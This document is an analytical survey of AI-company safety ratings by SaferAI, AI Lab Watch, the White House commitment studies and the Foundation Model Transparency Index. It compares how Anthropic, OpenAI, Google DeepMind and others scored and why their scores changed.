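### Why two scores fell in July 2025

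SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a five-point scale, and switched to percentages in July 2025. In the second round it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them above "weak". MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports Meta's first-round score as 14%, which would be 0.7 on the original scale. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in the first round, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

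SaferAI changed what it graded between 2024 and 2025, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had become less careful. In 2024 its researchers considered all of a company's relevant public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, but in 2025 they considered only the frameworks. They argued that a research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to a continuing practice. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. These reasons are sensible, but the change removed credit that the two companies could previously have earned through their research.

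The companies had also weakened their policies. Anthropic's RSP sets out AI Safety Levels, tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic relaxed the third tier's requirements for protecting model weights from insiders a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that tier. SaferAI objected to the change and to the lack of a justification for it. It also found that the first RSP had a more detailed emergency procedure, with a numerical safety margin and plans to pause scaling, and that Anthropic would have scored higher if it had kept them.

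The published weights limit how much these changes could affect the score. Even if Anthropic had received full marks for its security threshold, emergency procedures and policy on pausing, it would have gained less than three points. Any larger fall would have to come mostly from the new method.

Google DeepMind had made some of its safeguards conditional on the rest of the industry adopting them. It had also removed a target date for putting them in place and replaced a fixed testing schedule with a promise of "regular" evaluations. The effect of dropping the schedule is the easiest to measure, since that criterion is worth 1.25 points and Google DeepMind earned about a tenth of them. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 frameworks under the 2025 rules to fully separate the effect of changes in the frameworks from the effect of changes in the scoring rules.

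Since then SaferAI has kept its method fixed, which makes later comparisons more reliable. Anthropic's apparent fall from 35% to 34% in March 2026 seems to be due only to rounding. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of the RSP, and adding up the individual criterion scores gives about 34.7%. That rounds to 35%, but averaging the four dimension scores after rounding them gives 34%.

### Commitments that became weaker

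Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was preparing the paper, so its researchers could compare the old and new versions line by line.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI said outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it had dropped this commitment and said only that it might show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and later changed this to "may notify". SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on several criteria, and the company's total fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in March 2026.

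Google DeepMind's changes are harder to see in its total score, which was 20% both before and after it revised its framework. The company had defined one danger as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the new version, it removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced three named internal councils responsible for safety decisions with an unspecified "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to weigh the extra risk from its own model against the risk that competitors already posed. SaferAI marked down all of these changes, so either improvements elsewhere made up for them or their effects were too small to change the rounded total.

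Anthropic had a clause similar to Google DeepMind's. It reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Since its first framework, OpenAI had added a comparable clause and dropped safety drills and a programme for finding unknown risks.

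Companies have a reason to want such clauses, because a careful developer that stops may lose its position to a less careful one. But if several companies measure their safeguards against one another, each can lower its own in response to the others, and the total danger can grow even though they all follow their policies. SaferAI is right to prefer a fixed limit, because the document is supposed to restrain a company under competitive pressure.

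SaferAI's researchers are cautious about inferring motives for these revisions. A company may learn that an old commitment was badly designed, or continue a practice it no longer describes publicly. They object mainly to the lack of explanations, and they give Anthropic some credit for publishing extensive reasoning when it removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. An explanation makes such a decision easier to judge, but the company is still less bound than before.

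That revision came too late to affect Anthropic's score. SaferAI's criterion on stopping development has a weight of 3.25%, and Anthropic scored 50% on it under the old policy. A drop from 50% to zero on this criterion would lower a company's overall score by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

### Promises and practice

SaferAI's researchers accept that a company may not keep the promises they grade, and give an example. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The model's cyber test results also exceeded danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published the following month. Yet xAI shares the highest score, 75%, on the criterion about telling the public which risks its models pose, a misleading score for readers who want to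 know how xAI behaves.

Scoring written frameworks can also underrate a company's safety work. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI wants companies to do this to identify unknown risks, but it gave Anthropic no credit because the practice does not appear in the RSP. SaferAI's researchers say they cannot tell whether the company still does this work or tried it only once.

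A framework can score well for detail without showing that its measures work. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of specifics such as its encryption standards. xAI scored 0% for saying that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon gave outsiders much more to check, but the difference in scores is only weak evidence that Amazon's model weights are harder to steal.

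SaferAI's criteria also mainly cover whether a process exists and give little weight to how well a company designed it. A company could define a clear danger threshold but set it so high that its tests would miss the danger. It could also promise an outside audit but hire an auditor who lacks the expertise. Anthropic's audit commitment has a similar limit. It scored 75% for promising an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, and the auditors need not assess whether those procedures make anyone safer.

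SaferAI's researchers reply that they chose practices companies should put in writing. A low score means that a company has publicly described an inadequate way of managing risk, whatever it may do in private. This is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of accountability, since managers can drop an unpublished precaution without outsiders noticing. The researchers do not claim that a high score proves a company is safe.

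Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates a commitment in its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to weaken the wording, for example by replacing "will" with "may". SaferAI's scoring, by contrast, rewards firm wording. A company that cares about both its score and its legal exposure is safest promising only what it already intends to do, and saying so clearly.

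On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some of these scores may be high because, as the researchers point out, it is easier to make ambitious promises when one's models are not yet powerful enough to trigger them. The leading developers could perhaps still learn from these companies. SaferAI also helped G42, which ranks third, write its framework, and discloses this in the paper. Working with its examiner gave G42 an obvious advantage, so its rank deserves less trust than the others.

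### Fair standards for a young industry

SaferAI took its standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop them, often by studying accidents. Advanced AI has no comparable history, and its developers are trying to anticipate disasters that have not happened. Anthropic's score of 34% against these standards may therefore reflect only how young its industry is.

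SaferAI's researchers call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They do not claim that a company could reach 100% now, but they argue that companies could do much better. Their main evidence is that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the strongest commitment already made by one of its peers on every criterion. Anthropic would gain 17 points by doing this.

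The ceiling is a better answer in governance, where it is 75% against a median of 20%, than in some other areas. Companies have long used risk committees and internal audits, and AI developers can adopt them without solving a scientific problem. Anthropic scored 0% on one criterion because it has no management risk committee, and 25% on another because its board has no committee devoted to risk. G42 had committed to a management committee and OpenAI to a board committee, and each scored 90%. Anthropic would raise its overall score by about three points if it matched them.

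In risk analysis and evaluation, every company did badly and the ceiling is only 28%, so copying the best of them would not help much. SaferAI's researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, so it seems harsh to mark a company down for not stating one. But a company can still say which outcomes it considers unacceptable, as Meta did, or ask a regulator what the limit should be.

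For some criteria the ceiling is also too low, because a practice that no company has adopted adds nothing to it, however easy the practice would be. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, though making that promise requires no scientific advance. The researchers' more general caution also applies, since a commitment that suits one company may not suit another, and nobody has tried to carry out all of the best ones together.

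How harshly to judge a low score depends partly on the framework's purpose. Vague and changeable wording may be appropriate if a company uses the framework to try out ideas about managing risk, but it undermines a framework that regulators, investors and the public are supposed to hold the company to. SaferAI's researchers say that current frameworks suit the first purpose better, but leave readers to decide which purpose a framework should serve. Anthropic largely settled this for its RSP by presenting it as a public commitment when it introduced the policy, so it is fair to grade the RSP on whether outsiders can tell when Anthropic has broken that commitment.

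## AI Lab Watch, a checklist kept by one analyst

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. He considered anything a company had made public about what it was doing, whereas SaferAI gives a company no credit for safety work that its framework leaves out. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", although Michael Keenan did most of the web development.

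He had first hoped to attract public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he realised that he was not on track to. He published the site anyway, largely to find out whether it was worth continuing. When readers urged him to make a simpler version for a wider audience, he replied that it would need criteria that more people accepted, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to build one soon. About seven months later, the Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index, which fits most of that description.

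In May 2025 he rewrote the scorecard from scratch, and Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, designed a new site for it.

### From a list of actions to a percentage

Stein-Perlman began with actions that he thought AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks. He made each action a criterion and scored every company on it from public information. He combined the criteria into seven category scores and the category scores into an overall percentage, using weights at both stages. The weights reflected how important something was for safety at the time and how much outsiders could learn about it from the evidence, so an important subject could have a low weight if there was little evidence about it.

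The 2024 version rated companies partly on whether they let outside testers check their models for dangerous capabilities. A reader pointed to a press report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI safety institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman agreed that this counted, but warned against giving the company too much credit. As far as he could tell, the institute had tested only a version with its safety training and filters in place. Such a test reveals less about what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards.

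The categories in the 2025 version are mostly about preparing for much more powerful models. "Scheming risk prevention" covers precautions against models with hidden aims, especially when a company uses them internally. "Extreme security" means protecting model weights and code from even the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Companies earn marks under "boosting safety research" for publishing their own work and for giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models. The 2024 version also had a category for internal governance, which included whistleblowing policies, but he dropped it in the rebuild. Governance scores therefore don't contribute to Anthropic's lead in the table below, as they do to its lead in the AI Safety Index.

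### Scores in July 2025

These are the scores on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
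| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Stein-Perlman made small changes to the scores before he stopped updating the site in September. For example, he raised Meta and xAI to 6% on risk assessment and OpenAI to 9% on misuse prevention, and lowered Google DeepMind to 52% on safety research. The leader in each category stayed the same.

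About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points came from risk assessment and safety research. Scheming, misuse and extreme security together counted for 45 of the 100 possible points, and Anthropic earned about 2.4 of them. In Stein-Perlman's judgment, then, the leading company was good at studying dangers and helping others study them, but had done very little to prepare for them.

Google DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic in three categories. It led by only a few points on scheming and security, where the scores were so low that the order hardly matters, but on planning it led by 26% to 14%. If only these three categories counted, with their relative weights unchanged, Google DeepMind would score about 10% and Anthropic about 5%. On sharing risk information, Anthropic was barely ahead of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind was well behind xAI.

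Anthropic's overall lead doesn't depend on the exact weights. If all seven categories counted equally, the top three would stay in the same order, with scores of about 26%, 20% and 15%. Even if Google DeepMind had matched Anthropic's 44% on risk assessment, Anthropic would have stayed about two points ahead.

### The evidence on planning

Google DeepMind's high score for planning is probably due largely to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). In it, the company's researchers propose ways to prevent misuse of very capable AI and to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Stein-Perlman said he had not read most of the paper but was "quite happy" with its extended abstract, partly because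 the company could put the plan into practice quickly.

He went into more detail that August, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). He called Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment good in the abstract but not credible without more detail or openness. In its RSP, Anthropic merely promised to write an affirmative case for safety once its AI could do the job of an entry-level researcher. He thought Anthropic was doing good work on the problem and could have written a somewhat more convincing plan. OpenAI, which scored 0% on planning, had left it unclear when its safeguards would apply, and he thought some of its proposed ways to show that a system was safe were confused.

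Google DeepMind was ahead on planning mainly because it had written more down. Stein-Perlman did not think this mattered much. He thought safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on good plans than on whether their leaders would agree to measures that required moderate sacrifices. That may be why planning had the lowest weight of the seven categories.

### Readers' objections

Several readers thought the deployment category in the 2024 version penalised companies for releasing model weights. A company that lets anyone download a model can't check who its users are or cut off those who abuse it, so it could not meet some of the criteria. The readers objected that releasing weights was not clearly harmful while models were weak. One argued that a company should get full marks if it assessed the risks well and then released a model whose benefits outweighed them.

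Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed and suggested also giving the marks to companies that showed they were ready to introduce such checks once their models became dangerous enough. He did not think this would change any company's score, presumably because he saw no company that both released its weights and had a good enough policy for deciding when to release them. The 2025 misuse category applies only "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", and only to models that customers use through a company's own servers. This addresses much of the objection, though Meta still scored 0%.

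Others thought Google and Microsoft should have scored higher on security in 2024 than Anthropic and OpenAI, because they had far more experience protecting valuable data. Stein-Perlman shared this impression of Google. He said it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and asked for suggestions. By July 2025 Google DeepMind led the category with only 5%, and Microsoft had 0%. These scores measure preparation for an attack by a powerful state, so a company with a low score could still have excellent protection against ordinary criminals.

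He had a better answer when a reader said OpenAI deserved credit for promising 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. He replied that OpenAI had promised only a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and could spread it over four years, so it might amount to little by 2027. Another reader later asked whether he would lower OpenAI's score, since the team no longer existed.

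A reader from the Center for AI Safety complained that the scorecard claimed to cover extreme risks in general but was mostly about AI that escapes human control. That remained largely true after the rebuild, when scheming alone accounted for 21% of the weight. Stein-Perlman told visitors to the site that he worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who worries more about fraud or discrimination will learn little from his percentages.

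One supporter of the project wrote that people worried about AI risk were often accused of preferring Anthropic because of social ties, and that many had only a shallow answer when asked how it differed from OpenAI. He thought a list of concrete differences would help them.

Stein-Perlman belonged to the same circles, so the accusation could apply to him as well. But in May 2024 he wrote on his blog that the independent trust meant to oversee Anthropic might be powerless, and he called on the company to share the details. This is weak evidence against a halo effect, because he scored every company in every category and there is no second scorer to compare him with.

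### Doubts about the numbers

When Stein-Perlman (2025) relaunched the scorecard, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing", conveyed a lot of real information and had no better substitute. He knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the table helped readers find the interesting material, which would otherwise be buried in a lot of prose.

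Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give scores based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. A company would presumably get 100% for fully carrying out every action on the list, so Anthropic's 27% means that Stein-Perlman gave it a little over a quarter of the available credit. Because he chose the list as well as the scores and weights, the percentage is only as reliable as his judgment of what companies should do. The figures are more useful for comparing companies on the same list than for measuring how much of the whole problem any of them has solved. In 2024, when a reader asked for a way to try other weights, Stein-Perlman posted a spreadsheet that anyone could copy and change.

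### Evaluation reports that did not support their claims

At the time of the relaunch, Stein-Perlman started a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, to analyze companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He described it as roughly the only analysis of these tests in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Companies used the tests to argue that a model could not, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. His main finding, published in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), was that companies gave results and concluded that their models were safe, but usually didn't explain how the results led to that conclusion.

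OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices, but did not explain why it believed they could not do so yet. Google DeepMind published the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for concern about biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant, and Stein-Perlman considered at least two of them absurd. He was less critical of Google DeepMind's hacking tests, because the scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous.

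Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies often failed to get the best performance out of their models, which makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from the older one. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. In another case, outside researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests but let the model use tools and reason step by step, and its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous, but he argued that Meta's tests could not have shown that it was safe.

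He admitted that he had picked his examples of weak testing because they were bad, so they do not show how common the problem was. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that models were much less useful in real work than their test scores implied, but a company that believes this can say so in its report. The finding affects how to read the main scorecard. Risk assessment had the largest weight there and gave Anthropic most of its lead over Google DeepMind. Anthropic scored highest in that category, at 44%, but even it had not explained why its results ruled out danger.

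Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not know what followed from all this. He doubted that test results much influenced companies' decisions about safeguards or releases.

By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their claims. They now said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and relied on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters against misuse were robust. He was less convinced by the companies' claims about preventing the theft of model weights. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised criminals, but its security standard did not cover threats from many insiders, and he pointed out that outside attackers can often hack an insider.

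### After September 2025

That August article included a small scorecard from AISafetyClaims.org, with a warning that parts of the site did not yet cover GPT-5 or recent news about xAI. In September, Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch but might return to it or hand it over to someone else.

The project had looked fragile from the start. At the launch he asked for help finding an institution to house it and said that readers' reactions would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it. He posted nothing on his blog between early November 2024 and mid-April 2025. Working alone let him write about Anthropic's rewritten RSP in October 2024 and OpenAI's rewritten framework the following April without assembling a panel or waiting for the next edition, but it also meant that nobody else was responsible for continuing the project when he stopped.

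The analyst stopped updating the scorecard five months before Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment. Anthropic's score of 27% therefore describes the company as it was in the summer of 2025, and the scorecard missed the most useful test of whether its grades followed conduct.

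## Counts of promises kept and facts disclosed

AI Lab Watch's percentages depended on one analyst's judgment. Other researchers have tried to rely less on judgment by checking a fixed list of items, such as the promises companies made to a government, against what the companies have published. Most of these counts mark each item yes or no, which leaves less room for a halo effect than SaferAI's seven-step scale. Anthropic came first in a count from 2023 and missed first place by one item in another from August 2025. In a December 2025 count, it came fourth, behind IBM and two smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs.

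### Policies and recommended practices

On 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for developers of advanced AI. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15 researchers, then compared the policies with the practices. They gave 2 points if a policy met a practice, 1 if it might and 0 if it did not, so the maximum score was 84. At least two people checked every score.

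Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

Anthropic did particularly well on what the government called responsible capability scaling, because it was the only company that had already published a policy for it, its RSP. The three companies just behind it lost most of their points there. Google DeepMind was still preparing its policy, OpenAI had announced one but not published it, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Anthropic led Google DeepMind and Microsoft by only about six points out of 84, so its lead may have resulted from publishing first. That is to Anthropic's credit, but competitors could remove this advantage by publishing their own policies, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI later did.

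Anthropic lost points mainly on how it collects and audits training data. It seems to have thought that the government was asking only about user data, so it said nothing about the rest. Because of this omission, the reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic audited its data.

All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too vaguely. None met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their training data, or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it. A high score in this review shows that a company had a written answer to most of the government's questions in October 2023, but doesn't show whether the company acted on those answers. The review was less independent of other ratings than it looks, since Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch was one of its nine named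 authors.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley made a similar comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they assessed the companies against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, probably taken from the university's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025). They found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release. eWEEK gives no scores or ranking, so its account is some evidence that the four companies need to improve, but not evidence about which is the most careful. Close alignment with such a list would also not show how well a company carries out each practice.

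### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* For instance, they split the commitment to research societal risks into four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

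They then looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. This rule treats every company alike and lets each control its own score, but it also means a journalist's discovery of a broken promise could not lower the company's score.

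OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 24 points (80%), Google 23 (77%) and Microsoft 22 (73%), while Amazon and Meta had 20 each (67%). Apple, which had signed last, had four (13%). The average was 53%. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies whose published tests covered every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only ones that shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

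The two leaders received different answers on seven indicators:

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to detect insider threats | Yes | No |
| Reporting a model's limitations | Yes | No |
| Reporting appropriate uses | Yes | No |
| Limiting access to model weights to staff who need it | No | Yes |
| Advancing privacy | No | Yes |
| Supporting AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer | No | Yes |
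| Supporting education and training for students and workers | No | Yes |

The last two belong to a commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which has little to do with safety in the usual sense. Anthropic offered courses on using Claude, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the courses were not aimed at students, workers or the wider public. If that commitment were excluded, Anthropic would have led OpenAI by 24 points to 23. But if the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI's lead would grow from three percentage points to eight.

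Anthropic also lost a point because its RSP described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to model weights. With one clearer sentence, Anthropic might have matched OpenAI's score.

Anthropic was just as lucky with some of its points. It made no models that generate images or sound, so Wang and colleagues gave it all four watermarking points by default. It earned two more for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members share information about risks. All sixteen companies, including Anthropic, received one point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. Seven of Anthropic's 24 points came from joining organisations or from not making a certain kind of product. Leaving out the watermarking indicators for every company would lower Anthropic's score to 77% and OpenAI's to 81%, but it would not change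 the order at the top.

Scoring the yes/no questions also required judgment. Two researchers scored each company separately and at first agreed on only 76% of the 480 answers. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, and settled it by talking with their co-authors. With about a quarter of the answers open to dispute, a one-answer lead means very little. The count does support the weaker claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence on more of their promises than most other signatories.

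It is harder to tell whether the companies kept their promises to the White House. Anthropic got its point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy says it has a programme for this, so the evidence is the company's own statement. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about the encryption, but they credited any constructive step, whatever else the company did, because the White House had never defined what protecting children required. They doubt that such broad commitments mean much.

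A high score in this study shows that a company had documented at least one step towards most of its promises. It doesn't show how large the steps were, or whether the company would have taken them anyway. A low score may be unfair, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and Apple, for example, may have done more than its four points suggest.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. A newer set may be easier to check. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with the White House in September 2026, focused on internal controls and independent audits. If the auditors publish what they find, researchers could score these promises on evidence other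 than the companies' own descriptions.

### A hundred facts about each company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, was published in December 2025 and measures only disclosure. A foundation model is a large, general model that its developer or others can adapt to many uses. The index scores 13 companies and their flagship models on 100 yes/no questions, with one point for each yes. Of these questions, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

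These questions are more specific than the White House's promises, and two scorers working separately agreed on 89% of the answers. Examples include whether a company discloses the size of its training data, the amount of water it used to train the model, and its whistleblower protection policy.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic was fourth with 46 (though one passage in the paper says 43), the highest score among developers of the most powerful models. Google had 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 41.

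The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask what is in a model before they build a product on it. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data. It was also the only company to release code that outsiders could use to train and run its model. These disclosures don't make IBM the most careful company about severe risks. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had found no published evidence that it met any of the White House indicators on testing for dangers or protecting model weights. IBM scored 53% in that study, equal to the average.

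The following table shows the share of points that IBM and three leading developers earned on some of the subjects in the index:

| Subject | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data | 12 | 25% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Computing power | 9 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Risks | 5 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 5 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
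| Usage data | 5 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 57% | 71% | 43% | 100% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 5 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Anthropic earned only three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, all of them for how it acquires data. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and many see their computing power as a competitive advantage. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk may not care that Anthropic doesn't disclose its carbon emissions or payments for licensed data. Anthropic earned seven of the ten points for risks and built-in safeguards, behind only IBM, which earned nine. OpenAI also earned seven, so none of Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI came from the two subjects closest to safety. It came from subjects such as Anthropic's rules for users and its data on how people use Claude, about which it has published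 unusually detailed studies.

Across the whole index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same answer to 85 questions. Anthropic alone earned the point on 13, and OpenAI alone on two. One of OpenAI's two was for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic also had a bug bounty. Running it was enough to earn both White House points on the subject, but Anthropic missed the index point because it had not published key terms of the programme.

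Anthropic might have scored higher in 2025 if it had submitted a report on its practices. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, shows that the company did so in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74%. The index team therefore compiled Anthropic's report from public documents, with help from a search agent that ran on Anthropic's own Claude 4, and checked what the agent found.

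A company that writes its own report can earn points for facts it had not disclosed before, and those that did so scored considerably higher on average. Every company could also respond to its initial score, and these responses raised scores by nearly ten points on average. Of the six companies that sent no report, Anthropic scored highest, 14 points ahead of DeepSeek. The index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering it, although a company known for openness about safety could be expected to make that effort.

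These results are compatible with the AI Safety Index of July 2026, in which Anthropic led on information sharing. The Future of Life Institute did not grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs there, and it asks mostly about information that bears on safety. Anthropic can be more open than its main competitors, particularly about safety, and still withhold most facts about how it builds its models.

The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But part of the fall occurred because they made the questions stricter, kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, and added four low-scoring companies. The nine companies they had also scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025. Comparing companies with one another is safer, since all of them were scored on the same new questions. Anthropic lost five points and OpenAI lost 14, which widened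 the gap between them from two points to 11. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain facts. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer reported how much energy it had used for training.

### Protecting model weights

The transparency index gives a company a point for disclosing how it prevents the theft or unauthorised release of its model weights. Suppose one company fully and honestly describes its weak security, while another keeps its weights on isolated machines, monitors everyone with access, and says nothing in case the details help an attacker. Only the first company would get the point, although its weights would be much easier to steal.

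Eight of the 13 companies got this point, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IBM and AI21 Labs. IBM and AI21 Labs let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so there is little reason to steal them, and the point is almost no evidence of how well these two companies prevent harm.

Results on this subject were much worse in the White House study, whose evidence ended a year earlier. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 17% for weight security and gave 11 of the 16 companies a score of zero. (Their tables give an average of 23%, because they award full marks to the software company Palantir, which the text lists among the 11.) The two studies cover different companies and questions, but another reason for the better result, according to Wan and colleagues, is that some companies published new information in response to the index. This was useful to the public, but a company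 can disclose its security measures for the first time without improving them.

Disclosure still makes it easier to hold a company to account, and Wan and colleagues argue that a company can give the level of detail they ask for with little or no harm to its security. Outsiders can object to a weak measure only if they know about it. SaferAI, for instance, could criticise Anthropic's weakened rules on insiders because they were public. Anthropic nevertheless got the transparency index's point for weight security because it had described its measures, and whether they had become weaker did not affect the score.

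## Whether the ratings agree, and what they share

Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. This agreement is much stronger evidence if the raters reached their results independently than if they relied on the same documents or began with the same good impression of the company.

### Anthropic's results side by side

The table shows Anthropic's latest result in each rating as a share of the maximum score, with gaps in percentage points. On the AI Safety Index, the maximum is 4.3 (an A+) and an A is 4.0. The other raters don't give letter grades, so the table counts 90% as an A, a common American convention. SaferAI's row comes from its March 2026 paper, although the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings again in July.

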